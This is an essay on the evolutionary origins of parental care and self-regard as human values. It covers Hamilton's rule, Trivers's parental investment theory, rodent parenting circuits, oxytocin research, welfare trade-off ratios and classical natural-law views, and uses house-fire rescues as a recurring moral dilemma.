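# Parental Care and Self-Regard: Evolved Human Values and the Moral Dilemmas Between Them

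## What it means to trace a value to evolution

Human beings, like other mammals, feed and protect their young, and they also try to stay alive and do well for themselves. Biologists trace both dispositions to natural selection. Parental care is the motive and behaviour of feeding, protecting and rearing young at some sacrifice to the carer. Self-regard covers self-preservation, self-interest and a sense of one's own worth, which usually but not always occur together. Most people treat a child's safety and their own survival as good reasons to act, and philosophers since antiquity have suspected that much of morality develops from parental care and self-regard.

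A house fire can bring parental care and self-regard into conflict within seconds. *Father dies after going back into burning home* (ABC News, 2026) describes a fire in Hollywood, Maryland, on the Sunday of the Fourth of July weekend. The fire service received a report that a child was trapped inside. The child's father went back in to search, and firefighters later found him dead on the second floor. The child had already escaped. The next month, in St. Paul, Minnesota, a woman went back into her burning home and died shielding her daughter (Hunter, 2026, *St. Paul fire on Magnolia Ave*).

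A parent in the same position might believe that her son is upstairs and know that the smoke may kill her. Care for him gives her a reason to go in, and so, perhaps, does the thought of what she would think of herself if she stayed out. Her fear and everything she still wants from her life give her reasons to stay outside. If a younger child is holding her hand, parental care gives her reasons both to go in and to stay. Philosophers call a case like this a moral dilemma if she has strong moral reason to do each of two things and cannot do both.

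The settled advice from fire services is never to re-enter a burning building. In *Fire Escape Planning*, the City of Charleston tells residents to report a missing person to the dispatcher instead, because firefighters have the skills and equipment for a rescue. A tip sheet from the City of Costa Mesa applies the rule to both people and pets. In Maryland, following it would have saved a life and left the child no worse off. But the warning also suggests that parents are inclined to go back in, since cities do not usually warn against things that nobody is inclined to do.

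### Selection, function and motive

Natural selection acts on inherited differences that affect how many of an individual's offspring survive to breed. The more successful variant becomes more common with each generation. An individual's fitness is, roughly, the number of surviving offspring it can be expected to contribute to the next generation. Inclusive fitness also counts the individual's effect on the reproduction of its relatives, who carry many of the same genes. Small differences in fitness compound over generations. Suppose that one parent in a hundred guards its young, that the rest abandon theirs, and that offspring behave as their parents did. Suppose also that guarders raise 10 per cent more young to breeding age over their lifetimes, even after accounting for the drawbacks of guarding, such as the later broods lost when a parent dies defending an earlier one. The ratio of guarders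 to abandoners then grows by a factor of 1.1 in each generation. After a hundred generations it has gone from 1:99 to about 139:1, and guarders make up more than 99 per cent of the population.

In biology, an adaptation is a trait that spread because of its effects on reproduction. Fear and parental care are standard examples. An adaptation's evolved function is the effect on reproduction that explains why the trait spread.

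The mother need not be thinking about any of this. Her motive is that she wants her son out of the house. The spread of genes helps to explain why human beings have wants like hers, but she may never have heard of a gene. The Maryland fire shows how much a motive can differ from its evolved function. The father died searching for a child who was already safe, so his search did nothing for the child's survival. His wants and beliefs are enough to explain why he went in. The evolved function explains why parents have such wants at all, and that explanation depends on the average results of countless protective acts, most of them far less dangerous than his.

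The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* draws a similar distinction between two kinds of altruism. Psychological altruism means caring about someone's welfare and deliberately benefiting them for their own sake. Biological altruism concerns only benefits to the reproductive fitness of others. It requires no intention, so biologists can find it in many species.

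Parental love evolved because it spread the parents' genes, but that does not make it selfishness in disguise, as some people argue. Selection can produce parents who keep their children alive by producing parents who care about their children. If people really wanted copies of their genes, men would compete to donate sperm, and couples who could conceive would have little use for contraception. The motive behind self-regard also differs from its evolutionary function. A woman of eighty who backs away from a fire does so because she is afraid of burning, even though she will have no more children to protect.

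### Drives and values

A value is something a person endorses and treats as a reason. People also teach their values to children, argue about them and hold others to them. Not every motive is a value. Hunger, for example, is a drive that pushes a person towards food whether or not she approves of it, and someone who is fasting may wish it gone.

The parent on the grass can do all of this. She can be ashamed that the heat drives her back, or feel only terror and still judge that she ought to go in. She would think badly of a neighbour who left a child inside out of indifference. She can dispute the fire service's rule, and a fire officer can reply that a dead parent is no help to a child who is already standing in the street. A cow that charges a dog to protect her calf has the same drive but, as far as anyone can tell, she can't judge her own feelings, disapprove of other cows or argue about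 a rule.

A value counts as basic here if a person cares about the thing for its own sake and treats it as a reason for acting, and if nearly all societies recognise it in some form. A child's safety and one's own life are strong candidates. But the evolution of a drive only partly explains the corresponding value. The explanation must also include what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls normative guidance, the capacity to be moved by judgments about how people ought to act and feel. On that account, sympathy and helpfulness without such judgments are only "proto-morality".

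The origin of normative guidance is unsettled. It may be an adaptation that spread because it made early human groups more cohesive and cooperative. Or selection may never have acted on it directly, and reflective animals may do it as a by-product of their general intelligence. Neither answer settles where particular moral judgments come from. Selection could have produced the capacity for moral judgment while people work out its content by reasoning, as they do in physics. Or the capacity could be a by-product while much older emotions steer the conclusions people reach with it.

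Many people, for example, believe they owe more to their relatives than to strangers. An inherited tendency to favour kin could have shaped that belief directly, or it could have shaped "family first" customs, which then shaped the belief. So saying that a value "comes from evolution" combines a claim about an inherited drive with a claim about how people developed that drive into a value. Evidence for the drive, such as a comparison with other mammals, gives little support to the claim about the value.

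### Explaining a value and justifying it

The word "ground" causes similar trouble. Saying that evolution grounds the value of parental care can mean either that evolution explains why people hold it or that evolution shows they are right to hold it. In 1975 the biologist E. O. Wilson proposed temporarily taking ethics from philosophers and turning it over to biology. He wanted to explain why people hold the moral views they do. A philosopher who asks where morality comes from is more likely to want to know what makes a moral principle correct, or why anyone has to obey it.

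Explaining the belief that a parent ought to run some risk for a child would mean citing ancestors whose protectiveness left them with more surviving young, and perhaps the customs that grew up around that protectiveness. Justifying the belief would mean citing the child's helplessness, the parent's part in bringing the child into the world, or simply how bad it is for a child to die. Someone can accept the whole explanation and still ask whether the belief is true. This is easier to see with a less attractive trait, such as the tendency to favour one's own group over outsiders. Selection may have produced that tendency too, but few would accept its origin as a defence of it.

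The two inquiries can overlap, however. If there are moral truths and people can recognise some of them, that recognition is part of the explanation for what they believe. People may believe that they should relieve the suffering of distant strangers partly because they have seen that pointless suffering is bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses this possibility to challenge Wilson's 1998 claim that causal accounts of the brain and evolution already cover most of what is known about moral behaviour. Philosophers still dispute whether there are moral truths that anyone can know, so the objection exposes an assumption in Wilson's claim but does not refute the claim.

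A debunking argument starts from an explanation of why people hold a moral belief and concludes that the belief loses support, because what caused it had nothing to do with whether it is true. The argument also needs a premise about what counts as good support for a moral belief, and that premise does not come from biology.

### An old pairing

The idea that ethics begins from these two dispositions is far older than Charles Darwin, who included parental affection in his theory of the moral sense. The Stoics, a philosophical school that began in Athens around 300 BC, built a system on this idea. In Cicero's *De Finibus* (Loeb translation, 1931), the Roman statesman Cato presents their case.

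Cato says that a living creature is attached to itself from birth, with an impulse to preserve itself and avoid whatever threatens to destroy it. His proof is that infants seek what is good for their health before they have ever felt pleasure or pain, so the first impulse to action must come from self-love rather than pleasure. The evidence is thin, because nobody has observed an infant that has yet to feel anything, but his next step does not depend much on it. As the child acquires reason, it sees order and harmony in conduct and comes to value this far more than the things it first wanted. Just as a man may come to value a new friend more than the person who introduced them, Cato says, people can come to value wisdom more than the instincts that led them to it. The comparison is a rather good account of origins because it allows that instinct comes first without making it the standard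 for judging later values.

Cato turns to parental love later in the same book. He argues that nature could not consistently have intended animals to bear young and yet made no provision for anyone to love them, and he cites the effort that even the lower animals put into raising their offspring. In his account, this impulse gives rise to a mutual attraction between human beings as such, which in turn leads to societies and states. Without this natural fellowship, he says, there would be no room for justice or benevolence. He even likens heroes such as Hercules, who protect the human race, to bulls defending their calves against lions. A creature that began by loving itself should now prefer the common advantage to its own, and it earns praise if it dies for its country. The argument depends mostly on the step from one's own child to every human being, which Cato asserts more than he argues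 for.

In the fourth book, Cicero credits philosophers other than the Stoics with first teaching that nature implants love of offspring in all animals. In the fifth, he describes affection for humankind as beginning with the parent's love for the child and spreading outward through the household. *The Family in De Officiis* (2023), a chapter on Cicero's later book about duties, finds the same idea in that book, where the small society of parents and children is an origin of the larger society and a seedbed of the republic.

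Thirteen centuries after Cicero, Aquinas gave both dispositions a place in natural law, the moral principles that he thought human reason could grasp unaided. He argued in *Summa Theologica* that good is what all things seek, so reason naturally grasps as good whatever humans are naturally inclined towards. The first of these inclinations, in his order, is to preserve their own being, which humans share with every substance. The second is to mate and rear offspring, which they share with other animals. The third, which comes from their reason, is to know the truth about God and to live in society.

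Aquinas held that inclinations belong to the natural law only so far as reason rules them, so having an inclination does not by itself justify acting on it. He also expected general principles to fail more often as cases become more specific. People should return goods they hold in trust, for instance, but it would be unreasonable to return them to an owner who means to use them to fight against one's country. By that standard, preserving life and rearing children are general principles, and people have to use reason to settle the particular case of the burning house, for which his list of inclinations contains no rule.

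Aquinas and the Stoics could move fairly easily from what is natural to what is good because they believed that a divine mind had arranged nature. Natural selection preserves traits that lead to more descendants, whether those traits are tender or cruel, so the fact that a trait evolved doesn't show that it is good. Anyone who wants to get from "human beings evolved to care for their children" to "human beings ought to care for their children" needs a further premise and has to explain where it comes from.

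Several questions follow. The first is how selection produced parental care and self-regard, and how much a parent will actually risk for its young. The second is how far the two dispositions can explain basic human values in general, and how many moral dilemmas are conflicts between them. The third is whether an evolved origin justifies a value, undermines it or does neither. This third question becomes practical with designed agents, artificial systems that pursue goals their makers chose or trained into them. A designed agent has no ancestors that survived by fearing fire or rescuing their young, so its makers have to decide how far human biology should determine what it values.

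## Parental care: why it evolved and how the mammalian brain produces it

In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton published a general rule that selection favours help between relatives when r times b is greater than c. The cost, c, is the average number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and the benefit, b, is the average number of extra offspring the recipient has as a result. Relatedness, r, is how much more likely the two are than random members of the population to share a given gene by descent. A parent's care for its child is the simplest case of such help.

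### Hamilton's rule for a parent and child

Suppose a rare gene variant makes parents a little more protective. When a parent with the variant protects one child, on average that child has b more offspring and the parent has c fewer other offspring. Each of those c offspring would have had a one-in-two chance of inheriting the variant, so the loss is c/2 copies. The protected child has a one-in-two chance of carrying the variant, and a carrier passes it to half of its offspring, so the b extra grandchildren bring b/4 copies. The variant spreads if b/4 is greater than c/2, or equivalently if b/2 is greater than c, where the one half is the relatedness of parent and child.

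The result also holds for a common variant, which the child might get from its other parent. Suppose that a share p of the population carries the variant and, for simplicity, that each animal has one copy of the gene, inherited from either parent with equal chance. A parent with the variant has a probability of 1 of carrying it, which is 1 − p above the population average. Its child inherits this parent's copy half the time and otherwise has the variant with probability p, so the child's chance of carrying it is (1 − p)/2 above the average. Extra offspring raise the variant's share of the population only to the extent that the animal producing them is above the average. Each extra offspring of the child therefore counts half as much as one the parent loses, whatever the value of p.

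Suppose a predator approaches a den where a mother has one pup. If she stays to defend it, its chance of living to breed rises from 50 to 80 per cent. An animal that lives to breed leaves two surviving young on average, so the benefit is 0.3 × 2, or 0.6. Her relatedness to the pup is one half, which reduces the benefit to 0.3. She can expect two more surviving young of her own, and defending the den carries a 10 per cent chance of death, so her expected loss is 0.1 × 2, or 0.2. Selection therefore favours defence. The break-even risk of death is 15 per cent, above which selection favours flight. If the pup were her grandchild, with a relatedness of one quarter, the break-even risk would be 7.5 per cent. The break-even risk also depends on how many young each animal can still expect to have, which biologists call reproductive value.

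### Why mothers care and fathers vary

The American biologist Robert Trivers proposed a theory of which parent will care for the young, a question Hamilton's rule does not answer. Trivers (1972), in *Parental Investment and Sexual Selection*, defined parental investment as anything a parent does for one offspring that raises its chance of surviving while reducing the parent's ability to invest in others. The size of an investment therefore depends on how much it reduces that ability, not on how much energy it takes. A bird that drives a predator from its nest may use few calories, but it has made a large investment if it was likely to die. Courtship and fights over mates do not count, because they do not help the resulting young.

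Parent and child will not agree on how much investment is enough. A mother is equally related to all her children, so selection favours mothers who stop feeding one child when a little more food would harm its siblings more than it would help that child. The encyclopedia entry *Robert Trivers* (2021) points out that a child shares all its genes with itself but only about half with a full sibling. Selection therefore favours a child that goes on demanding food until the harm to its full siblings is twice its own benefit. This is one explanation of why young mammals resist weaning.

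In most animals the female invests more in offspring from the start, because an egg is far larger than a sperm. Trivers argued that the sex that invests less then competes for the sex that invests more, and he looked for species where the usual pattern is reversed. In phalaropes, a group of wading birds, only the male sits on the eggs and looks after the chicks. Female phalaropes tend to be larger, brighter and more aggressive than the males, and they court males and fight over them. In pipefish and seahorses, males also invest heavily, and the brightly coloured females do the courting. These cases suggest that each sex's behaviour depends on how much it invests, and that caring is not female by nature.

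Anatomy commits mammals to the usual pattern. The embryo grows inside the mother, and she produces the milk after birth. Mammalian young are also usually helpless at birth, as *A Scientometric Approach to Review the Role of the Medial Preoptic Area* notes, so a litter without its mother normally dies. Trivers wrote that a female's large initial investment commits her to investing more. This argument works only if it is based on what replacing the litter would take, because her past investment is gone whether she stays or leaves. A mother who abandons a newborn litter needs another whole pregnancy to get back to the same point, while its father needs only another mating.

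Natural selection favors a mammalian father's care if it saves more of his young than he could have fathered elsewhere in the same time. Whether the young are his also matters. Trivers reports biochemical data showing that about 2 per cent of children among the San people of the Kalahari were not the offspring of their supposed fathers. At that rate, a man's average relatedness to the children he helps to raise falls only from 0.5 to 0.49. Where paternity is that reliable, lost chances to mate probably explain more of the variation in fathers' care than doubt about paternity does.

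Male mice show how closely care can follow a father's reproductive interests. Virgin males usually attack pups. According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard's Catherine Dulac and her team locate neurons tied to parental behavior* (2015), males become protective three weeks after mating, when their own pups might be born. They stay protective until pups reach the usual weaning age, about three weeks after birth, and then start killing again. A male does not need to recognise his own pups to avoid killing them, since a timer that starts at mating is usually enough.

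### The circuit for care

In female rodents, preparation for care starts before birth. Estradiol (an oestrogen) and progesterone rise steeply during pregnancy. Rats become more responsive to pups during the same weeks, even if a caesarean section ends the pregnancy early. Researchers can bring on maternal behaviour in virgin rats by giving them hormones in a pattern that imitates pregnancy.

Ammari, Monaca and colleagues, in *Hormone-mediated neural remodeling orchestrates parenting onset during pregnancy*, traced the effect in mice to cells that make a signalling molecule called galanin. These cells lie in the medial preoptic area, a small part of the hypothalamus at the base of the brain. The parental behaviour that pregnancy brings on depends on both hormones acting on them. Newswise's *Pregnancy rewires the brain for motherhood* reports that some of the resulting changes lasted at least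 a month after birth and that others seem to be permanent.

In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour*, Wu, Autry and colleagues (2014) had already shown that some of these neurons became active when mice of either sex looked after pups, while mating activated a different set. When the researchers destroyed the galanin neurons, parental care deteriorated markedly. Conversely, *Neural basis for behavioral plasticity during the parental life-stage transition in mice*, a review of this research, reports that virgin males stopped attacking pups when experimenters activated the neurons with light.

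Wu and colleagues also bred males with a defect in the vomeronasal organ, which detects pheromones. These virgin males cared for pups instead of attacking them. Catherine Dulac, who led the research, concluded that male mice have circuits for parental behaviour that are normally repressed. If so, selection could produce a caring father by lifting the repression at the right time, without building a new circuit.

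Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018), in *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, found that the galanin neurons take in signals from many parts of the brain and coordinate the movements, motivation, hormones and social behaviour involved in parenting. The review *Neuroendocrine Regulation and Neural Circuitry of Parenthood* describes two main routes out of the preoptic area. One leads to the midbrain and controls movements such as a rat arching its back to nurse. The other leads to the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, and probably makes pups attractive to the mother.

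Contact with the pups then helps sustain the motive. Harder, Febo and colleagues (2009), in *Pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine*, scanned nursing rats' brains and found that suckling activated the reward system, while cocaine suppressed it. Contact can also start the motive without a pregnancy. Wellcome's grant summary *Neural circuit remodelling by pregnancy and social experience* (2025) describes how female mice can become highly parental through repeated exposure to pups. Males have their own hormonal route. *A Neuro-hormonal Circuit for Paternal Behavior Controlled by a Hypothalamic Network Oscillation* reports that prolactin, best known for its part in milk production, excited 11 of the 13 galanin neurons recorded in virgin male mice.

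### How strong the motive is

In the 1920s the psychologist C. J. Warden and his students at Columbia University tried to measure different motives on one scale. They put a rat at one end of a box and food, water, a mate or a litter at the other, with an electrified grid between them. The rat first crossed four times without a shock and once with one, so that it learned what was on the other side and that the grid would shock it. The experimenter then counted its crossings for 20 minutes, each time giving it a moment with whatever it had reached before carrying it back to the start.

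Warden (1931) compiled the results in *Animal Motivation*. Ten mothers with litters less than a day old averaged 22.4 crossings. Thirsty rats averaged 20.4, hungry rats 18.2, and rats with access to a mate 13.8. These three averages come from the stage of deprivation or of the female cycle that produced the most crossings. Rats that had only a new box to explore averaged 6.0. Warden ranked the maternal drive first, but its lead over hunger and thirst was not statistically reliable. Individual mothers ranged from 7 crossings to 37. H. W. Nissen, who ran the experiment on mothers, also admitted that he had only common sense to justify equating a nibble of food with a few seconds beside the litter.

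The number of crossings varied with circumstances in Nissen's other groups. Nine younger mothers with first litters averaged 28.3. Five mothers who found their newborn pups in an unfamiliar cage averaged about half as many crossings as the original ten mothers, and so did mothers whose pups were five to seven days old. Nissen thought a mother might not recognise her litter in a strange place. He never tested mothers with an empty home cage, because he expected them to search it for the pups. Some of the 22.4 crossings may therefore reflect a wish to get home.

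The timing of the tests may also have raised the mothers' scores. *What can challenging reproductive contexts tell us about the rat's maternal behavior?* reports that female rats usually come into heat between 6 and 18 hours after giving birth, and Nissen tested the ten mothers after 12 to 20 hours. Rats in heat are more active. Being in heat can't be the whole explanation, because the mothers in the unfamiliar cage had given birth just as recently and crossed far less. The safest reading is that a new mother's drive to reach her pups is about as strong as severe thirst or hunger. The current was only 0.047 milliamperes, so the mothers were putting up with pain but not risking their lives.

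Later experiments made mother rats choose between pups and cocaine. Mattson and colleagues (2001), in *Comparison of two positive reinforcing stimuli*, taught mothers to associate one chamber with three pups and another with an injection of cocaine, at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The mothers preferred the pup chamber on the eighth day after giving birth, but preferred the cocaine chamber on days 10 and 16.

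Seip and Morrell (2007), in *Increasing the incentive salience of cocaine challenges preference for pup- over cocaine-associated stimuli*, made cocaine more attractive to mothers. Many mothers early in the postpartum period still preferred the pup chamber, while most later ones chose cocaine. Mothers in both periods liked cocaine about equally when the alternative was salt water, so the later mothers were probably less drawn to the pups. This fits Hamilton's rule. Pups benefit less from another hour of care as they become more independent, and a mother who stayed as devoted as on the first day would lose time she could put into her next litter.

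The mothers' choice between pups and cocaine also depends on the dose. In *Infralimbic Cortex Biases Preference Decision Making for Offspring over Competing Cocaine-Associated Stimuli*, Pereira and Morrell (2020) used only one milligram per kilogram because the mothers' preferences divided fairly evenly at that dose. When they numbed the infralimbic cortex, an area at the front of the brain, the choice shifted away from pups. When they numbed the neighbouring prelimbic cortex, no mother chose cocaine. Neither procedure had any effect when the rats were seeking only pups or only cocaine, so these areas seem to matter most when two motives conflict. The infralimbic result is harder to interpret, however, because numbing that area also interfered with ordinary maternal behaviour.

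### What oxytocin explains

Popular accounts often credit oxytocin, a hormone made in the hypothalamus, for parental love. Its clearest role is in nursing. Suckling triggers its release, which makes the milk flow. The pups of mice that lack the hormone or its receptor die shortly after birth because they get no milk. Oxytocin also affects behaviour. When experimenters stimulate the neurons that make it, virgin female mice retrieve pups as mothers do.

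Much of the case for oxytocin as the basis of attachment came from prairie voles, North American rodents that form lasting pairs and raise their young together. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, a review, reports that infusing oxytocin into the brain led females to prefer a partner to a stranger, and that a drug that blocks its receptor prevented this. Females with extra oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens were also more caring towards unfamiliar pups.

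Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, tested the idea by editing the receptor gene to breed three lines of voles with no working receptor. After a week with a mate, males and females from all three lines still preferred to huddle with their partner. In the two lines tested as parents, fathers and mothers spent as much time with their young as normal voles did, and the mothers nursed. But fewer of the mothers' litters survived to weaning, a difference that was statistically significant in one line, and the surviving pups weighed less. Poor milk flow is the most likely reason, though the mothers may also have nursed slightly less well.

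The drugs in the earlier experiments may also have acted on other receptors. Or voles that lack the oxytocin receptor from conception may develop another way to bond, perhaps using the related hormone vasopressin. Berendzen and colleagues found no increase in oxytocin or vasopressin, but they could not rule out subtler compensation. Removing the receptor from adult voles would be a better test. For now, it is reasonable to think that oxytocin normally contributes to attachment and care, but a mistake to treat it as their source. This matters for accounts of morality that give oxytocin a large role, such as the philosopher Patricia Churchland's.

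### From rodents to people

Researchers study human mothers with brain scans, hormone measurements and comparisons between groups, because they cannot destroy part of a mother's brain to see whether she stops caring for her baby. Several of the best recent studies follow women from before conception. Laura Pritschet and colleagues (2024) scanned one healthy woman 26 times, from three weeks before she conceived until two years after the birth. *Pandora's Box*, a digest of research, reports that her grey matter shrank over much of the brain as the pregnancy went on.

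*Hormonal and structural transformations in the caregiver's brain* describes a larger study by Camila Servin-Barthet and colleagues (2025), which found the same pattern in 127 women having their first child. Grey matter fell sharply during pregnancy and partly recovered in the months after birth, in step with changes in oestrogen. Neither the 32 women without children nor the 20 female partners of the pregnant women showed the change, although the partners were becoming parents too. Twenty partners is a small sample, but the comparison suggests that the change comes from pregnancy itself and that people can become parents without it.

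It is less clear what the change does for the baby. In *Maternal brain alterations based on neurotransmitter and hormone receptor distributions*, mothers who reported a better attachment 12 weeks after birth had more grey matter in several areas. At 24 weeks, those who felt less hostility towards the baby had less grey matter in the left hippocampus and amygdala. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found no significant link between attachment and grey matter at the time of the birth, according to *Time-sensitive changes in the maternal brain and their influence on mother-child attachment*. These findings are too mixed for anyone to judge a mother's devotion from a brain scan yet. Findings on what mothers respond to are more consistent. *A Call to Integrate Measures of Environmental Context into Research* reports that mothers' brains respond more strongly to their own babies than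 to unfamiliar ones, including in areas involved in emotion regulation and self-awareness.

Fathers, adoptive parents and grandparents also become devoted to children they did not carry. Men's testosterone tends to fall when they become fathers, and it is lower in those who do more of the daily care. The lower testosterone could be a cause of their caring, a result of it or both. The mice that became parental through contact with pups are a plausible model for these carers, but nobody has shown that the same cells produce parental care in people.

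Rodent evidence is most useful when it is consistent across several species. The preoptic area governs parental care in both rats and mice, and humans have the same region and pregnancy hormones, so it probably has some role in human care too. Findings about individual molecules are less reliable guides to humans. When mothers lack the oxytocin receptor, mouse pups die, but vole pups can survive to weaning. A finding that does not hold from one small rodent to another needs separate evidence before anyone applies it to humans.

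The strength of the motive is even harder to compare. A rat's preference for pups over cocaine had gone by the tenth day, whereas human parents often make sacrifices for grown-up children. There is some similarity, since clinical evidence that Pereira and Morrell cite suggests that wanting to care for a child helps some new mothers give up drugs. But these women may be acting on a judgement about what they owe the child, as well as on the urge that a rat feels. A mother can also make that judgement when she feels little of the urge. About 17 per cent of mothers have postpartum depression, according to *Traces of Parenthood but Not Pregnancy Loss in UK Biobank*, and some of them feel little for the baby. Many are ashamed of that and still feed and comfort the child because they believe they should.

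## Self-regard: self-preservation, self-interest and self-worth

A mother who looks after a baby she feels little for is acting on a judgement about what she owes it, and people also make judgements about what they owe themselves. "Valuing oneself" can mean three things. Self-preservation is the drive to stay alive and unhurt. Self-interest is the weight a person gives to her own welfare when it competes with someone else's. Self-worth is her belief that she matters and may make claims on other people. A person can have one of these without another. For example, a man can dread death and still think himself worthless, and a woman who gives away most of her income can still be sure that a burglar wrongs her by taking the rest.

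### Staying alive

Self-preservation begins with regulating the body. When a mammal's temperature drops, it shivers and feels cold, and the feeling makes it look for somewhere warmer. Pain works similarly for injuries. A cook pulls her hand back from a hot pan before she has decided to, and the pain that follows makes her rest the hand and avoid the pan next time. Fear arises before an injury, at signs that one may happen.

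Patricia Churchland thinks value begins with this machinery. The abstract of her lecture (University of Edinburgh, *Professor Patricia Churchland*, 2010) describes self-preservation values as values "in the most elemental sense". Her examples in The Montreal Review include looking for food when hungry and for warmth when cold. But these are drives, and they become values only when a person also thinks her life and health are worth protecting.

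None of these drives requires an idea of death. A mouse that runs from cats and drinks when it is thirsty will tend to stay alive without wanting survival in general. Human drives also respond to particular needs and dangers, so they leave people unprotected against some threats. Carbon monoxide can kill a sleeping family without alarming them, because people cannot sense it.

Natural selection does not favour survival as such. A honeybee worker that stings a mammal cannot pull her barbed sting out of its skin, so the sting tears away from her body and she dies. According to *Appetite for self-destruction*, a study of suicidal defence in stingless bees, losing the sting delivers more venom and releases a chemical that alarms other bees. Workers usually have no offspring, so a worker's death has a low cost under Hamilton's rule, and it may save a queen and brood that carry many of the same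 genes. The queen has a smoother sting, and *Queens stay, workers leave* points out that she can in principle use it repeatedly. Bumblebees defend their nests too, but *Envenomation Leads to Venom Protein Reduction and a Recovery Period* reports that they lack the anatomy that makes stinging fatal to honeybees.

Sockeye salmon die after breeding once. *Evidence for adaptive explanations of semelparity in animals* reports that males use up nearly all their fat and a third of their body protein on migration and spawning. Exhaustion and a rise in the stress hormone cortisol both contribute to their death. *Reproductive Suicide* reports that hormones bring on a rapid decline in many animals that breed once, and that removing the organs responsible can greatly lengthen their lives. Salmon probably evolved to breed only once because a fish that saved its strength would produce fewer young that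 season and have little chance of completing the journey again.

Ageing has a similar explanation. Suppose accidents and predators kill a fifth of a species every year, and each survivor has one offspring a year. Only about 11 per cent of animals reach the age of ten, and parents older than that produce about 11 per cent of all offspring. Now suppose a mutation kills its carriers just after they breed at ten, but until then increases the number of offspring they have each year by 15 per cent. Carriers leave about 2.6 per cent more offspring over their lifetimes than other animals, so the mutation spreads in a population of stable size.

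The biologist George Williams proposed this kind of trade-off in 1957. It builds on an earlier idea, summarised in *Senescence*, that selection weakens with age. *Evolution favours aging in populations with assortative mating* describes a related theory, that animals have limited resources to divide between reproducing and repairing their bodies. *Horizons in the evolution of aging* notes that several organisms do not decline with age, so ageing is not an inevitable result of long use.

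### The weight people give themselves

Almost everyone gives some weight to other people, so self-interest is a matter of degree. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that pursuing one's own good could be as rational as pursuing everyone's, while psychologists study how people actually divide their concern. John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and their colleagues propose that the mind uses a welfare trade-off ratio, the value a person places on someone else's welfare relative to her own. At a ratio of one, she values the two equally. At zero, she is indifferent to the other person's welfare, and below zero, she will accept a loss to make him worse off.

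In the simplest version of the theory, a person helps when the trade-off ratio times the benefit to the other is greater than the cost to herself. This is Hamilton's rule with the ratio in place of relatedness. But Hamilton's rule describes what selection favours, while the trade-off ratio is supposed to be something in the mind that guides decisions. Kinship is also only one influence on the ratio. *How the mind makes welfare tradeoffs* (Delton and Robertson, 2016) adds how formidable the other person is, how valuable he is as a cooperation partner, and how much is at stake.

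Delton, Jaeggi and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive foundations for helping and harming others*, measured the ratio using choices about imaginary money. Students in the United States and Argentina made 60 choices about their closest friend of the same sex and the same 60 about an acquaintance. In one series, they chose between $75 for the friend and an amount for themselves that fell from $109 to $4 and then below zero. A student who chose to lose $11 rather than let her friend get $75 would have a negative ratio.

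Suppose she keeps the money when she is offered $49 or more, but lets her friend have the $75 when her own share is $34 or less. Her ratio lies between 34/75, about 0.45, and 49/75, about 0.65, so the researchers assign her the midpoint, 0.55. Since 0.55 times 100 is 55, she should also give up $50, but not $60, for her friend to receive $100 if the theory is right.

The American students averaged 0.62 for friends and 0.34 for acquaintances, and the Argentine students averaged 0.75 and 0.50. Most answers were consistent. In 83 to 88 per cent of the American series, the student switched from keeping to giving at most once, which would happen about 1 per cent of the time if students answered at random. Mixing up the order of the choices made little difference.

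The results from two Amazonian peoples are less tidy. The 73 Shuar participants in Ecuador averaged about 0.45 for siblings, friends and acquaintances, although siblings share far more genes. Delton and colleagues suggest that a history of frequent killings has made even weak alliances valuable to the Shuar. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Among 23 Tsimane in Bolivia, who chose between amounts of rice, the average was 1.59 for an unknown member of their own people and 0.65 for an outsider. A few very generous answers raised both averages, and the median for outsiders was zero.

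The experiments show that people have fairly stable limits to their generosity, and that these limits often depend on who benefits. It is harder to show that the mind contains a precise ratio, because a student would also answer consistently if she had simply decided to give up about half of what her friend would gain. Delton and colleagues reply that the ratios were spread across the whole range and did not cluster at simple values such as a half or one. They accept that the simple formula fails when the stakes change, since people become more willing to sacrifice for relatives as the amounts rise and less willing to sacrifice for others. A ratio of 0.62 measured with dollars is therefore a poor basis for predicting whether a student would die for her friend.

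People also estimate how much weight others give them. Quillien and colleagues (2023) report that these estimates are statistically rational, even when based on little evidence, and seem to contribute to anger. A woman whose colleague makes her miss a train will probably forgive him if he did it to save his child. If he did it to finish his coffee, she has lost no more, but she has learned how little he values her time. Her anger may get him to treat her better. It may also express a belief that he owed her better treatment, and that belief goes beyond self-interest.

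### Esteem and self-love

The psychologist Mark Leary proposed that self-esteem evolved as a gauge of social acceptance. He argues that, in the human past, people who belonged to groups were more likely to survive and reproduce, and exclusion was disastrous. *Making Sense of Self-Esteem* (1999) describes a mechanism that monitors signs of how much other people value their relationship with a person. When the signs are bad, the person's self-esteem falls, and the unpleasant feeling motivates them to repair the relationship. On this theory, people who seem to be protecting their self-esteem are usually trying to avoid rejection.

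The theory explains why praise and love raise self-esteem, why failure and criticism lower it, and why events that other people know about affect it much more than private ones. In laboratory experiments, people felt worse about themselves when a group left them out for personal reasons, but not when the exclusion was random. Leary concludes that if low self-esteem is a reading on a gauge, programmes that raise self-esteem probably work by improving people's relationships, or their beliefs about those relationships.

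Other psychologists think the gauge measures something else. An older theory ties self-esteem to dominance, and the more recent hierometer theory, which JoVE summarises, ties it to status and admiration. Acceptance and status are hard to separate because groups tend to keep the people they admire. The best test cases are people who have one without the other, such as a feared manager whom nobody likes. A third account, terror management theory, holds that self-esteem protects people from terror of their own death. Leary accepts that experiments support parts of it, but not the claim that this is what self-esteem is for.

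A whistleblower whose colleagues shun her may still think well of herself. Leary could reply that she has absorbed other people's standards, perhaps her parents', or that she expects approval later. These replies may be right, but if approval from any imagined audience can explain her self-worth, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

Leary's theory casts some doubt on a distinction that Jean-Jacques Rousseau drew in *Discourse on the Origin and Foundations of Inequality among Men* (1755) between love of oneself (*amour de soi*) and *amour-propre*. Love of oneself is the natural concern that every animal has for its own preservation. In human beings, it produces humanity and virtue when reason directs it and pity softens it. *Amour-propre* is the wish to rank above others in esteem. Rousseau thought that it was artificial, and that it began when families settled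 near one another and gathered to sing and dance. People started to look at each other and to want others to look at them.

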